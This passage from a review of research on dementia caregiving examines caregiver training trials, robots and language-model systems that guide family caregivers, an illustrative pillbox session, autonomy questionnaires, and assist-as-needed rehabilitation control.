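The trials in Philadelphia, Nijmegen, Germany and England measured caregivers' confidence and the functioning of the people they cared for, but none recorded how caregivers helped with a task before and after training. They can't show whether anyone stopped overhelping, because confidence, functioning and the way a caregiver helps may all change separately.

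The closest evidence is indirect. Caregivers in Philadelphia used about 75% of the strategies that therapists suggested. In the review by Bennett and colleagues, caregivers who received therapy reported spending fewer hours assisting the person, with an effect size of 0.33. The caregivers may have cut out unnecessary help, or they may have given the person less help than the person wanted.

Caregivers' confidence is a poor substitute for this missing measurement. A son who fills the whole pillbox himself every Sunday may feel entirely competent because nothing ever goes wrong. The men in the Philadelphia trial began it more confident than the women in handling difficult behaviour, and they used fewer of the therapists' suggestions. They may still have helped well, but a programme that made the women as confident as the men would not necessarily have improved anyone's care.

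### Training professional staff

Studies in institutions have come closer to measuring help itself. *Maintenance and Rehabilitation of Independence in Old Age* (Baltes, Neumann and Zank, 1994) describes a program that trained nursing home staff to respond when residents did things for themselves, the reverse of the dependency-support script. Observers recorded what staff and residents did during care. Trained staff supported independence more often than untrained staff, and their residents behaved more independently. Because the study observed both staff and residents, it is better evidence than the family trials that changing how helpers behave can change how the people they help behave.

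Sánchez-Izquierdo, Santacreu and colleagues (2019), in *A training intervention to reduce paternalistic care and promote autonomy*, tried a much shorter programme with staff at three day centres and two nursing homes in and around Madrid. Forty-seven volunteers attended three weekly one-hour group sessions. They acted out ordinary situations, such as moving a resident from bed to another room, while colleagues watched for paternalistic behaviour, including using childish language, finishing a resident's sentences, and completing a task without asking whether the resident needed help. The volunteers also counted how often they did such things at work over two weeks.

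Afterwards the trained staff agreed less with paternalistic statements about care, while the views of the 71 colleagues in the comparison group did not change. The trained staff also reported more autonomy-promoting care in their centres than before, but the difference from the comparison group was not significant. Both groups worked in the same centres, so the untrained staff might have been expected to notice any real change in care too. Reports of paternalistic care did not fall, and the staff's counts of their own paternalistic behaviour fell too little to rule out chance.

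The comparison group consisted of staff who had declined the training, so the two groups probably differed in interest from the start. About half of the comparison group also did not return the first follow-up questionnaire.

An observer rated residents' functioning higher after the training than before, but the study had no untrained centres for comparison. The ratings covered grooming, the condition of clothing, conversation and general activity. A resident whom staff had groomed and dressed well could score highly on two of the five items, so the higher ratings don't show that residents became more independent.

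Neither study is direct evidence about families. Managers can send staff on a course, and colleagues can remind each other of it the next day. A son caring for his mother at home has no colleagues to remind him. Having known her all his life may make it harder for him to change how he helps, but he may also find it easier because he cares more about the result.

### What a device could take over

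The Dutch programme took about 18 hours of professional time for each family, ten of them in the home. A device could plausibly do some of the repetitive work, such as storing the agreed steps, replaying a demonstration, reminding the son to wait, and keeping him practising between visits and after the last one. Gitlin's therapists noticed that caregivers who had turned down a suggestion early on often asked about it at the last visit, when there was no time left to practise it. A device could repeat the suggestion in the third month.

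Feedback is harder to provide. The therapist at the kitchen table saw the son point to Wednesday. A pillbox with sensors in its lids could time the pauses but couldn't detect who opened a lid. Detecting the pointing would require a camera, which the mother and son's agreement rules out. They could change the agreement, but then the mother would be filmed every Sunday so that her son could learn to help her less.

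The German result also suggests that a device should be tested against one visit and a leaflet. A waiting list would be too easy a comparison, because families that get any attention may do better, or say they do. Raters who don't know which families had the device should watch recordings of the task and score both the caregiver and the person being cared for.

Other parts of the work depend on a trainer's judgement. Some of the caregivers in Germany seemed open to a change and then quietly resisted it. One owned the house and refused to let it be adapted. Another was so burdened that the therapist thought he needed extra professional support, perhaps from a psychologist. Repeating the advice might have done harm, so in each case the therapist had to decide whether to persist, try a smaller change or stop.

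Therapists also had to notice when the person with dementia had misunderstood why the therapists were there. At least one patient in Germany thought the procedure was a test of whether they should go into a nursing home. A therapist can see that someone is frightened, put the notes away and explain. A device that watches the mother fill her pillbox and scores each step might well make her fear the same thing, and she may not tell the device that she does.

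## Having a robot or AI system guide the caregiver

A device can help a family caregiver without scoring the care recipient. In the arrangement that Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz proposed, the device mostly speaks to the caregiver while the two people do the task together. It needs information about the task and who does which part, but it can leave most of the judging to them.

### What a guide can do

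Introducing the task and assigning roles are the easiest jobs, because the guide only has to read out what the family decided earlier. For the pillbox, the therapist's list already contains the roles. Hearing them every Sunday is mainly useful for the son, because if he starts filling Wednesday's compartment himself, both of them will have just heard that it is her job.

A guide can also tell the caregiver to wait, if it has a clock and some sign that the person has stopped. It can then suggest the next level of help, provided it keeps track of what the caregiver has already tried. Both are much harder if the guide has to detect the pause itself, because software still can't reliably tell whether someone is thinking or stuck. If the caregiver reports the pause by pressing a button, the guide needs no camera but depends on the caregiver's judgement.

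When the system prompts a caregiver to praise or correct, timing is mostly what matters. Baltes found that helpers tend to pay attention when somebody behaves dependently, so the best time to prompt the son to praise his mother is just after she has managed without him. Most corrections can wait until the final check.

The guide can also suggest that the caregiver ask the care recipient. If a son asks the guide whether his mother has had enough for today, it can reply, "You could ask her," even if it barely understands the question.

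Older people seem to care whom a robot addresses. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz describe a study by Shim, Arkin and Pettinati, who showed nine older people four acted videos of a patient and a caregiver. When the patient lost their temper, withdrew, tried to leave a therapy session or ignored a safety rule, a small robot spoke to the patient. The viewers accepted this for the safety rule. In the other videos they found the robot judgemental and commanding, and said it should have discreetly alerted the caregiver instead. The evidence is thin, but it favours a system that offers suggestions to the caregiver over one that tells the patient what to do.

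### A guided pillbox session

The session below is an untested illustration. It follows the therapist's list and the family's agreement, so the guide has no camera or microphone. The guide is a small speaker with a light and two buttons, one for the mother and one for her son.

The mother presses her button when she is ready. The guide speaks to her first: "You're filling the box today. Your son opens the bottles, and you check it together at the end. If you want to change that, tell him now." Then it tells him, "One bottle on the table at a time. If she asks you whether something is right, ask her what she thinks, but only once. After that, tell her." While she works, the guide is silent and the son keeps his hands off the box. If she stops, he presses his button, and a light comes on for ten seconds. He waits until it goes out. If she is still stuck, he presses again, and the guide says,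 "You could ask her which day comes next." He asks, and waits for the light again. If that doesn't help, the next press brings "You could tell her the day," and the one after that, "Ask her whether she'd like you to point or to do this one." At the next compartment, the guide starts again with the light. When she finishes a bottle, the son presses his button twice, and the guide chimes to remind him to talk to her, about the tablets or anything else. At the end, the guide asks her to read out the pharmacist's list while he looks at the box. If a tablet is in the wrong place, he says so and she moves it. She can stop the guide at any time by pressing her button. It then asks her once whether she wants a rest, wants her son to finish, or wants to leave it for now. She tells him, and he does as she says. If they leave the box unfinished, he asks her again before the next dose is due. If she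 objects to a particular tablet, they leave it out and ring the pharmacist before that dose is due. If she is about to swallow something she shouldn't, he stops her hand without pressing anything first, and tells her why. If she has already swallowed it, he rings the pharmacist or the doctor straight away, or an ambulance if she seems unwell.

The robot or AI system does not guide the caregiver when someone is in danger, because anything that waits for a button press is too slow. It could still display the telephone numbers to call.

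The button in step 3 gives the mother some protection against an impatient son. If he presses it after two seconds, she still gets twelve seconds in all. But if he fills Wednesday himself without pressing it, the guide can't detect that.

A less obvious flaw in step 4 is that the mother can hear the guide's advice to her son. When it says, "You could ask her which day comes next," she gets the hint before he has spoken, so advice meant for him becomes help for her, at a level he hasn't chosen yet. An earpiece would prevent this, but then she couldn't hear what the machine was telling him to do to her, or object to it. A better solution might be a card that numbers the levels of help, which they have both read, and a guide that displays only a number. She could look it up if she wanted to.

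### Children who taught and couples who talked

A guide is useful only if it changes how the helper behaves. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz illustrated their proposal with an experiment that measured the helper's behaviour, although the helpers were six to eight years old. *Can a Child Feel Responsible for Another* (Chandra, Sequeira and colleagues, 2015) describes the experiment, in which 40 children at a Portuguese school worked in pairs with linked tablets. One child played the teacher and the other the learner, who wrote letters and words such as *lua* (moon). Either an adult or the upper half of a Nao robot introduced the activity, assigned the roles and asked the teacher-child to correct the learner's writing.

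The teacher-children gave longer corrections when the robot was in charge than when the adult was. From this, Chandra and colleagues concluded that the children felt more responsible for the learner with the robot. But the children may have said less around the adult because the adult could do the correcting. A son alone with his mother has nobody else to leave the work to, so a robot might not affect him in the same way.

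If the effect did carry over, it might be unwelcome. A child learning to write *lua* probably benefits from a fuller correction, but the mother already knows how to put a tablet in a compartment. A son who feels more responsible for the result may be quicker to take the pill bottle and do it for her. The experiment supports the idea that a robot can influence a helper, but it found that the helpers gave more help.

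In the other closely related experiment, Utami and Bickmore had a humanoid robotic head lead couples through a warm-up task and two counselling exercises. In one exercise, each partner recalled three kind things the other had done recently. In the other, each asked for something their partner could do to show they cared. The head explained why each exercise was worth doing, asked the couple to begin and commented afterwards. A hidden person controlled the head, so the study tested how couples react to such guidance, not whether a machine can provide it.

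After the session, the couples had fewer negative feelings and reported more intimacy. A printed sheet asking partners to recall each other's kindness might have the same effect, although the couples said they preferred the robot to self-help material. Some also thought talking in front of the robot was easier than talking in front of a therapist would have been, because the robot seemed unbiased. Couples complained that its replies were generic and the session too rigid. Even those who already knew the techniques liked being reminded of them, which is encouraging for a device that mainly tells caregivers to wait.

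These couples were not in distress, and neither partner depended on the other for help with daily tasks, so either could have ignored the robot without consequence. But when a son caring for his mother ignores the guide, she loses a step she wanted to keep doing herself. Ignoring it herself may make her look uncooperative to the person who decides whether she can go on living at home.

### A week at home with a therapy robot

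No experiment has put a robot or AI system that guides caregivers into a home, but one has shown what relatives do when a robot is there to help a person with dementia. In *Co-STAR*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) lent a robot to nine people with diagnosed dementia for a week each. The robot delivered cognitive stimulation therapy, a programme of conversation and light puzzles that has improved thinking and quality of life in trials where people delivered it. The participants were 80 on average, and five lived alone.

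The system was a small Misty II robot with a microphone and a tablet. After the person pressed "start", it showed pictures of famous faces, places or objects and asked about them for roughly half an hour. It praised correct answers. After a wrong answer, it said something like "You're close" and then gave the correct one, so it did not offer graded assistance.

Akinrintoyo and Salomons had asked for one session a day. The nine participants completed 31, or 3.4 each, and missed 37:

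| Reason for missing a session | Sessions |
|---|---|
| No caregiver available | 10 |
| Technical failure | 8 |
| Loss of interest | 7 |
| Trouble with the tablet | 6 |
| Other things to do | 6 |

The most common reason was therefore that no relative was present, although the robot was supposed to work without one. Henry, who was 98 and lived alone, completed no sessions because his children visited only occasionally. Priscilla, 94, also lived alone, but her daughter came to operate the tablet and sat through all five of her sessions. Esther completed five sessions without a caregiver present, though she struggled to swipe the screen to unlock it.

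People who lived with family completed an average of 4.3 sessions, compared with 2.8 for those who lived alone. Most of that difference comes from Gideon, who liked technology and completed eight sessions. He lived with his partner but needed no help. Without him, the average for those living with family is 3.0. Completing sessions probably depended on whether someone who could work the tablet was there at the right time, which living together doesn't guarantee.

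Based on the researchers' description of who was present, a caregiver was in the room for 16 of the 31 sessions. Besides pressing buttons, relatives persuaded the person to try the robot, encouraged them to continue and often answered along with them. Benjamin's partner asked the researchers to halve the length of his sessions because she doubted he could concentrate for 30 minutes. Julia's partner called himself "the driving force" and said she would not have tried it on her own. Julia stopped after three sessions. She had also asked whether her name was going to be everywhere.

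It is hard to tell from this whether Julia's partner helped her do something she enjoyed or talked her into something she didn't want. He thought the sessions relaxed her and brought back memories of her childhood. He may have done both, and a robot that counts completed sessions would record both the same way.

A relative's presence could also help the person say more. When the robot asked Ray, 83, whether he had ever ridden a motorbike, he said yes. His daughter said, "Really?", and he told her it was before she was thought of. Because the robot had asked Ray directly, his daughter learnt something about him from a question she might otherwise have answered herself.

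Akinrintoyo and Salomons conclude that such robots need one mode for people using them alone and another for sessions with a caregiver. In the caregiver mode, the screen would show whose turn it is and each person's role, and the robot would support joint decisions. This seems right, because their robot compared the words it heard with an expected answer, so a correct answer from Priscilla's daughter could earn the same "Great job" as one from Priscilla. If the robot later used those answers to choose harder puzzles, it would be adjusting the difficulty to the daughter.

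Six of the nine participants did at least two sessions in the week. In an earlier trial in which people received the therapy one to one, usually from a relative, only 40% of pairs did that many. The comparison favours the robot because people are most interested in a new device in the first week. The researchers counted sessions, asked about usability and attitudes to robots, and interviewed people, but they did not measure the participants' autonomy. The robot also did not tell the relatives how to help, so their nudging and answering is useful evidence of what a guide would have to deal with.

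### Assistants that prompt the person

Other home systems help the care recipient directly and leave the caregiver to adapt. A student poster by Downs, *Novel Socially Assistive Robot for Alzheimer's and Dementia Home Care*, describes a mobile robot that two couples or families tried. When motion sensors detected that someone with dementia had stood at the microwave long enough to suggest confusion, the robot drove over and played a video showing how to use it. The goals each pair set included taking medication, making coffee and taking out the rubbish.

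Downs reports that the people with dementia became more independent and their caregivers less burdened, especially in the second pair. Two pairs are too few to establish an effect, but one caregiver described getting "rewarded more watching him being able to do these things", which suggests a benefit that guiding the caregiver might not provide. If a machine prompts his mother directly, a son who usually fills her pillbox can sit back and see how much she manages.

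Voice assistants have had longer trials. Zubatiy, Mathur and colleagues set up a commercial voice assistant in the homes of older adults with mild cognitive impairment, each of whom had a care partner. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) reviews this work. The first study followed ten pairs for ten weeks. Two more ten-week rounds brought the total to 26 pairs, seven of which tried a medication reminder in a 20-week study.

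That is long enough for the novelty to wear off, and the device was in the right place and both people could use it. But an ordinary voice assistant treats the partner as another user. If it reminds a woman to take her tablets, her husband may no longer have to, which could spare them both some nagging. It won't help him decide what to do if she hears the reminder but then stands at the cupboard looking puzzled.

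### Family caregivers in robot research

These studies are hard to apply to family care partly because roboticists have rarely studied family caregivers. *In Search of Informal Caregivers in HRI* (Tanqueray, Larsson and Winkle, 2024) reviews the 52 papers from a leading conference on human-robot interaction, from 2006 to 2023, that concerned health care and had human participants. Care recipients took part in 37 of these and professional caregivers in 20. Family caregivers took part in eight by most of the review's counts (one passage gives nine), and 15 papers did not mention them.

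Five papers studied only professional caregivers, but none studied only family caregivers. Eight included family caregivers, and four of these used workshops, such as the one where Kenneth designed his popsicle robot. Only one of the eight observed family caregivers with a robot in everyday life, and that robot was for children isolated by the pandemic. No paper in this sample therefore observed a family caregiver of an adult living with a robot.

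Tanqueray and colleagues covered a single conference, and their search ended before Co-STAR. Journals may have done somewhat better, but they chose the conference because other researchers tend to copy its methods. They also point out that half of the studies of robots in everyday use took place in elderly care institutions, where professional caregivers are easy to find, while relatives do most of the caring elsewhere.

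### Language models as coaches

A language model could make a guide less rigid because it can respond to what the son says instead of stepping through a list. So far, researchers have mostly used such models to teach caregivers between tasks or to comfort them.

Morris, Brown and colleagues built a system called RISE (*Transforming dementia caregiver support with AI-powered social robotics*, 2026). RISE is based on REACH, an established programme in which trained staff coach caregivers over several months. The robot Pepper asks the caregiver which problems they face, such as wandering or aggression, and suggests a topic. It gives a short presentation, answers questions and sets a five-question quiz, then leads a breathing exercise or a similar activity.

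RISE answers questions using GPT-4o, by now an old model, which first retrieves relevant passages from REACH's 300-page notebook for caregivers. The researchers tested RISE on 52 questions with reference answers written by experts. Three language models scored its answers at 87% or more for correctness and 92% or more for relevance, well above those of GPT-4o without the notebook.

The correctness score measures how closely an answer matched the expert's, not whether the advice would suit a particular mother. The notebook had no information about her, and the judges did not know her. Five university students evaluated the robot after using it, and two experts who had supplied its material evaluated it after watching a video. Both groups thought it spoke too fast. No family caregiver took part, and no care recipient was present. Morris and colleagues intend to test it with caregivers later.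 Even then, the son would have to remember the lesson when he sat down with the pillbox.

*An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (2026) describes a program that comes closer to giving advice during a task. A language model plays a person with dementia who needs help with an activity such as dressing. The user chooses the severity of the dementia and the setting, then responds as the caregiver. The program suggests four replies, each based on a different strategy: recognition, negotiation, facilitation or validation. Fourteen experts in dementia care tried it in 18 sessions and rated the realism of 112 replies from the simulated person.

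This could be a good way to practise what to say, but it is a poor way to practise staying silent, because the simulated person speaks and then waits for the caregiver to reply. The son could take as long as he liked to think, but he would never have to sit through his mother's silence.

Other systems deal with the caregiver's state of mind. In *Mapping Caregiver Needs to AI Chatbot Design* (2025), Shi, Yoo and colleagues had 16 family caregivers talk to a chatbot called Carey about eight prepared situations, including burnout and family tension. The caregivers liked that it was always available and did not judge them, but they worried about its accuracy, its lack of personal knowledge and becoming too dependent on it. Such support may protect autonomy indirectly, since exhausted caregivers often take over tasks from the person they care for, but Carey did not advise caregivers during those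 tasks.

We found no 2026 trial of a language model coaching a family caregiver during an everyday task. The studies of RISE, the simulator and Carey could not measure the care recipient's autonomy because that person was either absent or simulated.

### How guidance can go wrong

The most obvious danger is that the robot or AI system will talk over the care recipient, and speaking mainly to the caregiver makes this worse. Even a suggestion like "You could ask her" talks about the care recipient in front of her. Relatives also tend to answer for the person, as they did in the Co-STAR study, and a robot that accepts their answer encourages them to do it again.

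One remedy comes from research on group conversation. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz describe work by Matsuyama and colleagues, whose robot tried to bring a third person into a conversation between two others. People who watched recordings preferred the robot to speak to one of the two first, wait for a reply, and then pass the conversation to the third person without changing the subject. They also thought the robot should let the two talk back and forth twice before it intervened. In other experiments, a robot made people feel included just by looking at them. If the son answers for his mother, the guide could acknowledge what he said, then turn to her and ask, "Is that how you see it?" The participants in these studies were healthy, so she might need a longer pause before the conversation moves on.

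A guide may also follow its script when the evidence contradicts it. Suppose the mother stops because a pill is a new colour. A guide that only detects pauses will suggest that the caregiver ask her which day comes next, then tell her the day, and then point to it. But she knows the day and is worried, perhaps rightly, that the pharmacist has made a mistake.

Data from the device can mislead people too. According to *Remindful* (2026), a study of reminders in dementia care, a person's recorded responses to reminders also depend on what else was happening in the household, whether the reminder fitted their routine, whether they could use the device and whether it was working. Gideon missed two days with his robot because he had unplugged it. A log would suggest he had lost interest, but he was the keenest user in the study.

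*Remindful* recommends designing the system so that a caregiver interprets the record, instead of treating a missed response as a fact about the person. This helps if the caregiver asks the person what happened before deciding. Akinrintoyo and Salomons recommend that robots respond more to what people say and rely less on scripts, after Ray complained that the robot's questions were "predetermined". A language model could do this, but a more responsive guide can also improvise bad advice. A reasonable compromise is to let it discuss the new tablet freely but refer the family to the pharmacist for the answer.

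Devices also attract attention. That is useful when a robot is meant to give people something to talk about, but the mother needs to keep her eyes on the compartments. *Design and Evaluation of a Peripheral Robotic Conversation Companion* describes Kip1, a small robot that responded to couples' conversations with a gesture of curiosity if they sounded calm and of fear if they sounded aggressive. People glanced at it more than at a robot that moved without reacting, but it did not distract them more from what they were saying. The designers considered this a success, and it was for a conversation, but a glance may be enough to make someone counting tablets lose her place. Both robots moved, so the comparison also doesn't show how much less distracting it would have been to have no robot.

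The remedy is to keep the guide in the background, which is why the illustrated session uses a light and long silences. But the guide shouldn't appear only when something goes wrong. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz warn that people may come to see a robot that does as a "watchdog" and associate it with unpleasant moments. If the light comes on only when the mother is stuck, everyone in the kitchen will soon recognize it as a sign that she is stuck. The chime after each bottle is meant to prevent that, and the son could also turn on the light now and then while she is doing well.

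Caregivers also have to look after the device. Downs calls caring for both the person and the robot a "dual burden". One of her caregivers thought the benefits outweighed the work, but Benjamin's partner struggled with the tablet and the Wi-Fi connection and managed only one short session that week. Tanqueray and colleagues cite interviews about medication in which family caregivers were reluctant to adopt new apps because they would have to learn the app and then teach it to the person they looked after.

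Features meant to help caregivers can also add to their work. In *CareMirror*, Shi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) showed 14 caregivers a prototype that regularly asked how they were coping. The caregivers valued the attention, but said that repeated check-ins could become one more demand and that going back over bad days did not always help. They also wanted to decide what was shared with their doctors, and automatic sharing might have made them less honest. The son would probably react the same way to a pillbox guide that asked him to rate each session. The guide should let him skip anything that isn't needed for the next step, and someone else should set it up and repair it. The research team in Downs's study couldn't provide technical support around the clock, and a family that buys such a robot would need to know who does.

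The last problem is that a coach hearing only from the caregiver will tend to solve the caregiver's problem. This is harder to notice because the caregiver may be delighted with the advice, and some caregivers already want a machine that takes their side. *Inform, Coach, Relate, Listen* (2026), which examines how language models perform different supporting roles, includes instructions for a "Coach" to help a caregiver decide what to do now and in the coming days, and to offer one change of routine tied to the problem described. Suppose the son writes that filling the box on Sundays takes 40 minutes and ends in an argument. "Fill the box yourself on Saturday evening" would be calm, practical and specific, but it would also end his mother's part in the task.

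The coach could instead start from the therapist's list of what she wants. If a suggestion would take away a step marked "keep", the coach would have to phrase it as a question for the son to ask her. Many caregivers might welcome that limit. *AI-Care* (2026) describes adult children who organise a parent's schedule from a distance and want tools that the parent can use independently, with the children supporting the parent rather than directing them.

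His 40 minutes matter too, and he would soon stop using a coach that ignored them. The coach could first suggest changes that don't require his mother to give anything up, such as asking the pharmacist whether all those bottles are still necessary, or inviting the friend from next door to sit with her every other Sunday.

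## Checking that autonomy is preserved and withdrawing help

A family that uses a pillbox guide will probably judge it by whether the box is filled correctly. That matters because a wrong dose can be dangerous, but a caregiver can always improve the result by doing more of the task himself, and so can the guide. If it announces the right tablet and compartment every time, his mother will make fewer mistakes because she has less to work out.

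### What to record besides the result

Five other measures fit on a card beside the pillbox:

- Steps done alone: the steps she completes without help from her son or a prompt from a device, which the COACH trial didn't count as help.
- Average level of assistance: the highest level of help she got on each step, from 0 for none to 9 for total assistance, averaged over the steps.
- Choices offered and respected: how often her son asked her about something that was hers to decide, such as when to start or take a break, and then did what she said.
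- Refusals honoured: how often she said no, to a tablet or to help, and he accepted it.
- Her own rating: her answer, from 0 to 4, to "Did you decide as much as you wanted to today?"

The first two measures exclude steps that she has handed over, such as opening the bottles, because otherwise her son would get a worse score for doing what she asked. Since the levels are not evenly spaced, it also helps to keep the figure for each step.

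The son should not do all the counting, because a caregiver will not write down help he gives without realising it, such as pointing at Wednesday. The friend from next door could fill in the card one Sunday a month, and no camera would be needed.

Suppose the son gets tired of spending 40 minutes on the box. By April he fetches everything, reads the labels aloud, points to each compartment and does the final check alone. All the numbers here are invented:

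| | January | April |
|---|---|---|
| Compartments right before the final check, over four Sundays | 25 of 28 (89%) | 28 of 28 (100%) |
| Help with fetching the box and bottles | 0 | 9 |
| Help with reading the dose | 0 | 9 |
| Help with finding the next compartment | 2 | 4 |
| Help with putting in the tablets | 0 | 0 |
| Help with comparing the box with the list | 2 | 9 |
| Steps done alone | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
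| Average level of assistance | 0.8 | 6.2 |
| Choices offered and respected | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Refusals honoured | 2 of 2 | None made |
| Her own rating | 3 | 1 |

Someone who looked only at the top row would think he had done well. The lack of refusals in April is also easy to misread, because she may have had nothing to object to or may have stopped bothering to object.

Now suppose that he changes nothing about his approach, but her dementia advances over a year:

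| | January | The next January |
|---|---|---|
| Compartments right before the final check, over four Sundays | 25 of 28 (89%) | 24 of 28 (86%) |
| Help with fetching the box and bottles | 0 | 0 |
| Help with reading the dose | 0 | 3 |
| Help with finding the next compartment | 2 | 4 |
| Help with putting in the tablets | 0 | 2 |
| Help with comparing the box with the list | 2 | 5 |
| Steps done alone | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
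| Average level of assistance | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Choices offered and respected | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Refusals honoured | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Her own rating | 3 | 3 |

The extra help is right in this case, because without it she would probably make more mistakes or give up the task, and she still decides about as much as before. But she does one step in five alone, as in the April example, so a family that tracked only independence would see the same loss in both cases. The family can tell them apart by her choices and her rating, provided that she can still give a rating and feels free to give a low one.

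### Questionnaires about autonomy

Researchers who want to compare many families need a more standardized tool than a card, such as the Engagement and Independence in Dementia Questionnaire (EID-Q). The person rates how true each of 26 statements is, from 0 to 4. One statement is "I can make my own decisions as much as I'd like to". The scoring key of the Norwegian version (Aldring og helse, 2024) groups the statements into daily activities (six), decisions (four), taking part in activities (three), support from others (seven) and reciprocity, meaning the chance to give something back (six).

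In *The development and preliminary psychometric properties of two positive psychology outcome measures*, Stoner, Orrell and colleagues (2017) describe how they wrote a questionnaire on independence for people with dementia. They talked to nine people with dementia and eight carers, drafted 28 statements, revised them with five experts and tried them on 33 people with dementia. They then dropped two statements that fitted poorly with the rest. Participants had said that too much help was frustrating and that too little could feel like neglect, and the wording takes account of this. A woman who has gladly handed over a task can still agree fully with a statement that includes "as much as I'd like to", but she would score lower on a test of what she does alone.

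The developers' page, *The Engagement and Independence in Dementia Questionnaire (EID-Q)*, says that a carer or professional should not fill in the questionnaire on the person's behalf. In the pilot, carers' views often differed from those of the person they cared for, especially on the statement "I can look after myself as much as I need to". If the son completed the form, he would be rating his own help.

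*Psychometric Properties and Factor Analysis of the Engagement and Independence in Dementia* (Stoner, Orrell and Spector, 2018) reports the main test of the questionnaire's reliability, on 225 people with dementia in England. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to different questions are related, was 0.92, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. When people answered again a week later, the agreement between their two scores was 0.77, where 1 would be perfect.

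That is respectable for comparing groups but weak for following one person. The usual formula for the smallest change that is unlikely to be ordinary week-to-week variation gives

1.96 × √2 × √(1 − 0.77) ≈ 1.3 standard deviations

The mother's total would therefore have to fall a long way before anyone could be confident that the change was real. The total also correlated strongly with depression (−0.74), so a low score might mean that she is depressed, that her son is taking over, or both. It covers friendships and support as well as decisions, so it could rise because a neighbour visits more often, even if her son is making more of her choices.

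Harding, Morbey and colleagues (2020), in *A Core Outcome Set for Nonpharmacological Community-Based Interventions*, checked 76 questionnaires against 13 outcomes that people with dementia, carers and professionals had agreed were important. None passed, but they considered the EID-Q the best available, with 19 of its 26 statements relevant. They noted that nobody had tested whether its score changes when the person's situation does. Alam, West and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of outcome measures for people living with dementia*, also found no information on this. So if a trial of a caregiver guide found no difference on the EID-Q, that could mean that the guide had no effect or that the questionnaire failed to detect one.

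All 33 people in the pilot could give informed consent, so their dementia was probably mild. Those who completed the forms by themselves missed more questions than those who answered in an interview. For someone with more advanced dementia, an interviewer and a shorter set of questions may be the only practical option.

The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale (BPNSFS) is a more general measure. Its manual (Van der Kaap-Deeder, Soenens and colleagues, 2020) defines autonomy as a sense of volition and psychological freedom. Eight of the scale's 24 statements concern autonomy. Four describe satisfaction, such as feeling free to choose what one does, and four describe frustration, such as feeling forced to do things one would not choose. People rate each statement from 1 to 5.

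Scoring satisfaction and frustration separately is useful because low satisfaction does not necessarily mean frustration. A woman who finds counting tablets dull may score low on both. If her son makes her count them every Sunday because independence is good for her, her frustration should rise even though she now does every step alone. Because the card measures steps done alone, the result of his pressure would count as a success.

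The scale's reliability is less certain for someone like her. Its developers first validated it with university students in four countries, and alpha for its parts ranged from 0.64 to 0.89, according to *Basic psychological need satisfaction and frustration in major depressive disorder*. *Psychometric Properties of the Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale* describes an adapted version for adults with mild to borderline intellectual disability. Among 186 of them, autonomy scores taken two weeks apart correlated at 0.81. That is encouraging for people who need simpler wording, but dementia is usually less stable than intellectual disability. The 2020 manual lists no version for dementia.

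A subscale named "autonomy" also may not measure autonomy well. The CASP-19, a questionnaire on well-being in later life, has an autonomy subscale. In *The psychometric properties of the control, autonomy, self-realisation and pleasure scale (CASP-19)*, Stoner, Orrell and Spector (2018) tested the questionnaire with people with dementia. The whole questionnaire was internally consistent, with an alpha of 0.86, but Alam and colleagues report that alpha for the autonomy questions was only about 0.5, so a change in that score would be hard to interpret.

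At home, the single question on the card is probably more useful than any of these, because it is about one task she has just finished, although nobody has validated it. *A Self-management App for People Living With Mild Dementia (PRIDE)* planned to ask people how independent they felt compared with three or six months earlier, which is hard to judge for someone who may not remember that far back.

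### Telling decline from overhelping

If the card shows that the mother is getting more help than in January, her son can briefly give her less to find out whether she needs the extra help. This is an illustration, not a validated test.

He picks a step that she wants to keep doing and where a mistake would be safe, such as finding the next compartment. He tells her what they are trying and asks whether she minds. They do it at her usual time, when she is rested, and keep the rest of the routine the same. If he has been pointing to Wednesday (level 4), he now says nothing until the light has gone out, and then gives only an instruction (level 3). If she gets stuck or upset, he goes back to pointing straight away. He repeats this on two more Sundays.

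If she usually carries on, he was helping too much with that step and can stay at the lower level or try an even lower one. If she gets stuck every time, she needs the help for now.

He can learn very little from a single failure. If she can manage with an instruction four times out of five, she will still fail on one Sunday in five. The chance that she fails on all three Sundays is only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, assuming the Sundays are unrelated. If she has a cold all month, the three failures are closer to one piece of evidence than three.

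The test shows whether she needs the help now, but not why. After a year of pointing, she may be stuck because of her dementia, because she has had no practice, or because she has concluded that her son doesn't expect her to manage. Avorn and Langer's puzzle experiment suggests that the last is possible. If she wants to do the step herself again, they could practise it for a few weeks, starting with enough help for her to succeed and gradually reducing it. If she improves, overhelping probably caused at least part of the loss. If she doesn't, he should return to the higher level of help and stop testing that step for a while, because repeated failure is unpleasant.

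If the change is sudden, for example if she could fill the box last Sunday but can't follow the task at all today, the family should ring a doctor instead of experimenting. An infection, a stroke or a new medicine could be the cause.

### Letting help fade

Rehabilitation engineers encountered a measurable form of overhelping. After a stroke, a person may practise reaching while a robot supports the weak arm. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* describes an experiment in which the robot learnt from each person's errors how much force to add. The participants let it do most of the lifting.

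Engineers call this slacking, though the term does not imply laziness. *Review on Patient-Cooperative Control Strategies for Upper-Limb Rehabilitation Exoskeletons* describes it as the motor system economising on effort. The person supplies just enough force to complete the movement and the machine supplies the rest, so the movement looks good, as the pillbox did in April.

The remedy was to make the robot withdraw its help unless errors gave it a reason to continue. Controllers that do this are called "assist-as-needed", and many use a rule of this form after each movement:

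next help = f × current help + g × error

The forgetting factor, *f*, is the share of the current help that carries over. The gain, *g*, is how much help the robot adds for each unit of error, where error is the size of the mistake, whatever its direction.

Suppose a robot carries 50% of the weight of a man's arm. Let *f* be 0.8, and let *g* be 2 percentage points for each centimetre by which he misses the target:

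| Round | Current help | Error | Carried over (0.8 × help) | Added (2 × error) | Next help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 3 cm | 40.0 | 6 | 46.0% |
| 2 | 46.0% | 2 cm | 36.8 | 4 | 40.8% |
| 3 | 40.8% | 1 cm | 32.6 | 2 | 34.6% |
| 4 | 34.6% | 6 cm | 27.7 | 12 | 39.7% |
| 5 | 39.7% | 3 cm | 31.8 | 6 | 37.8% |

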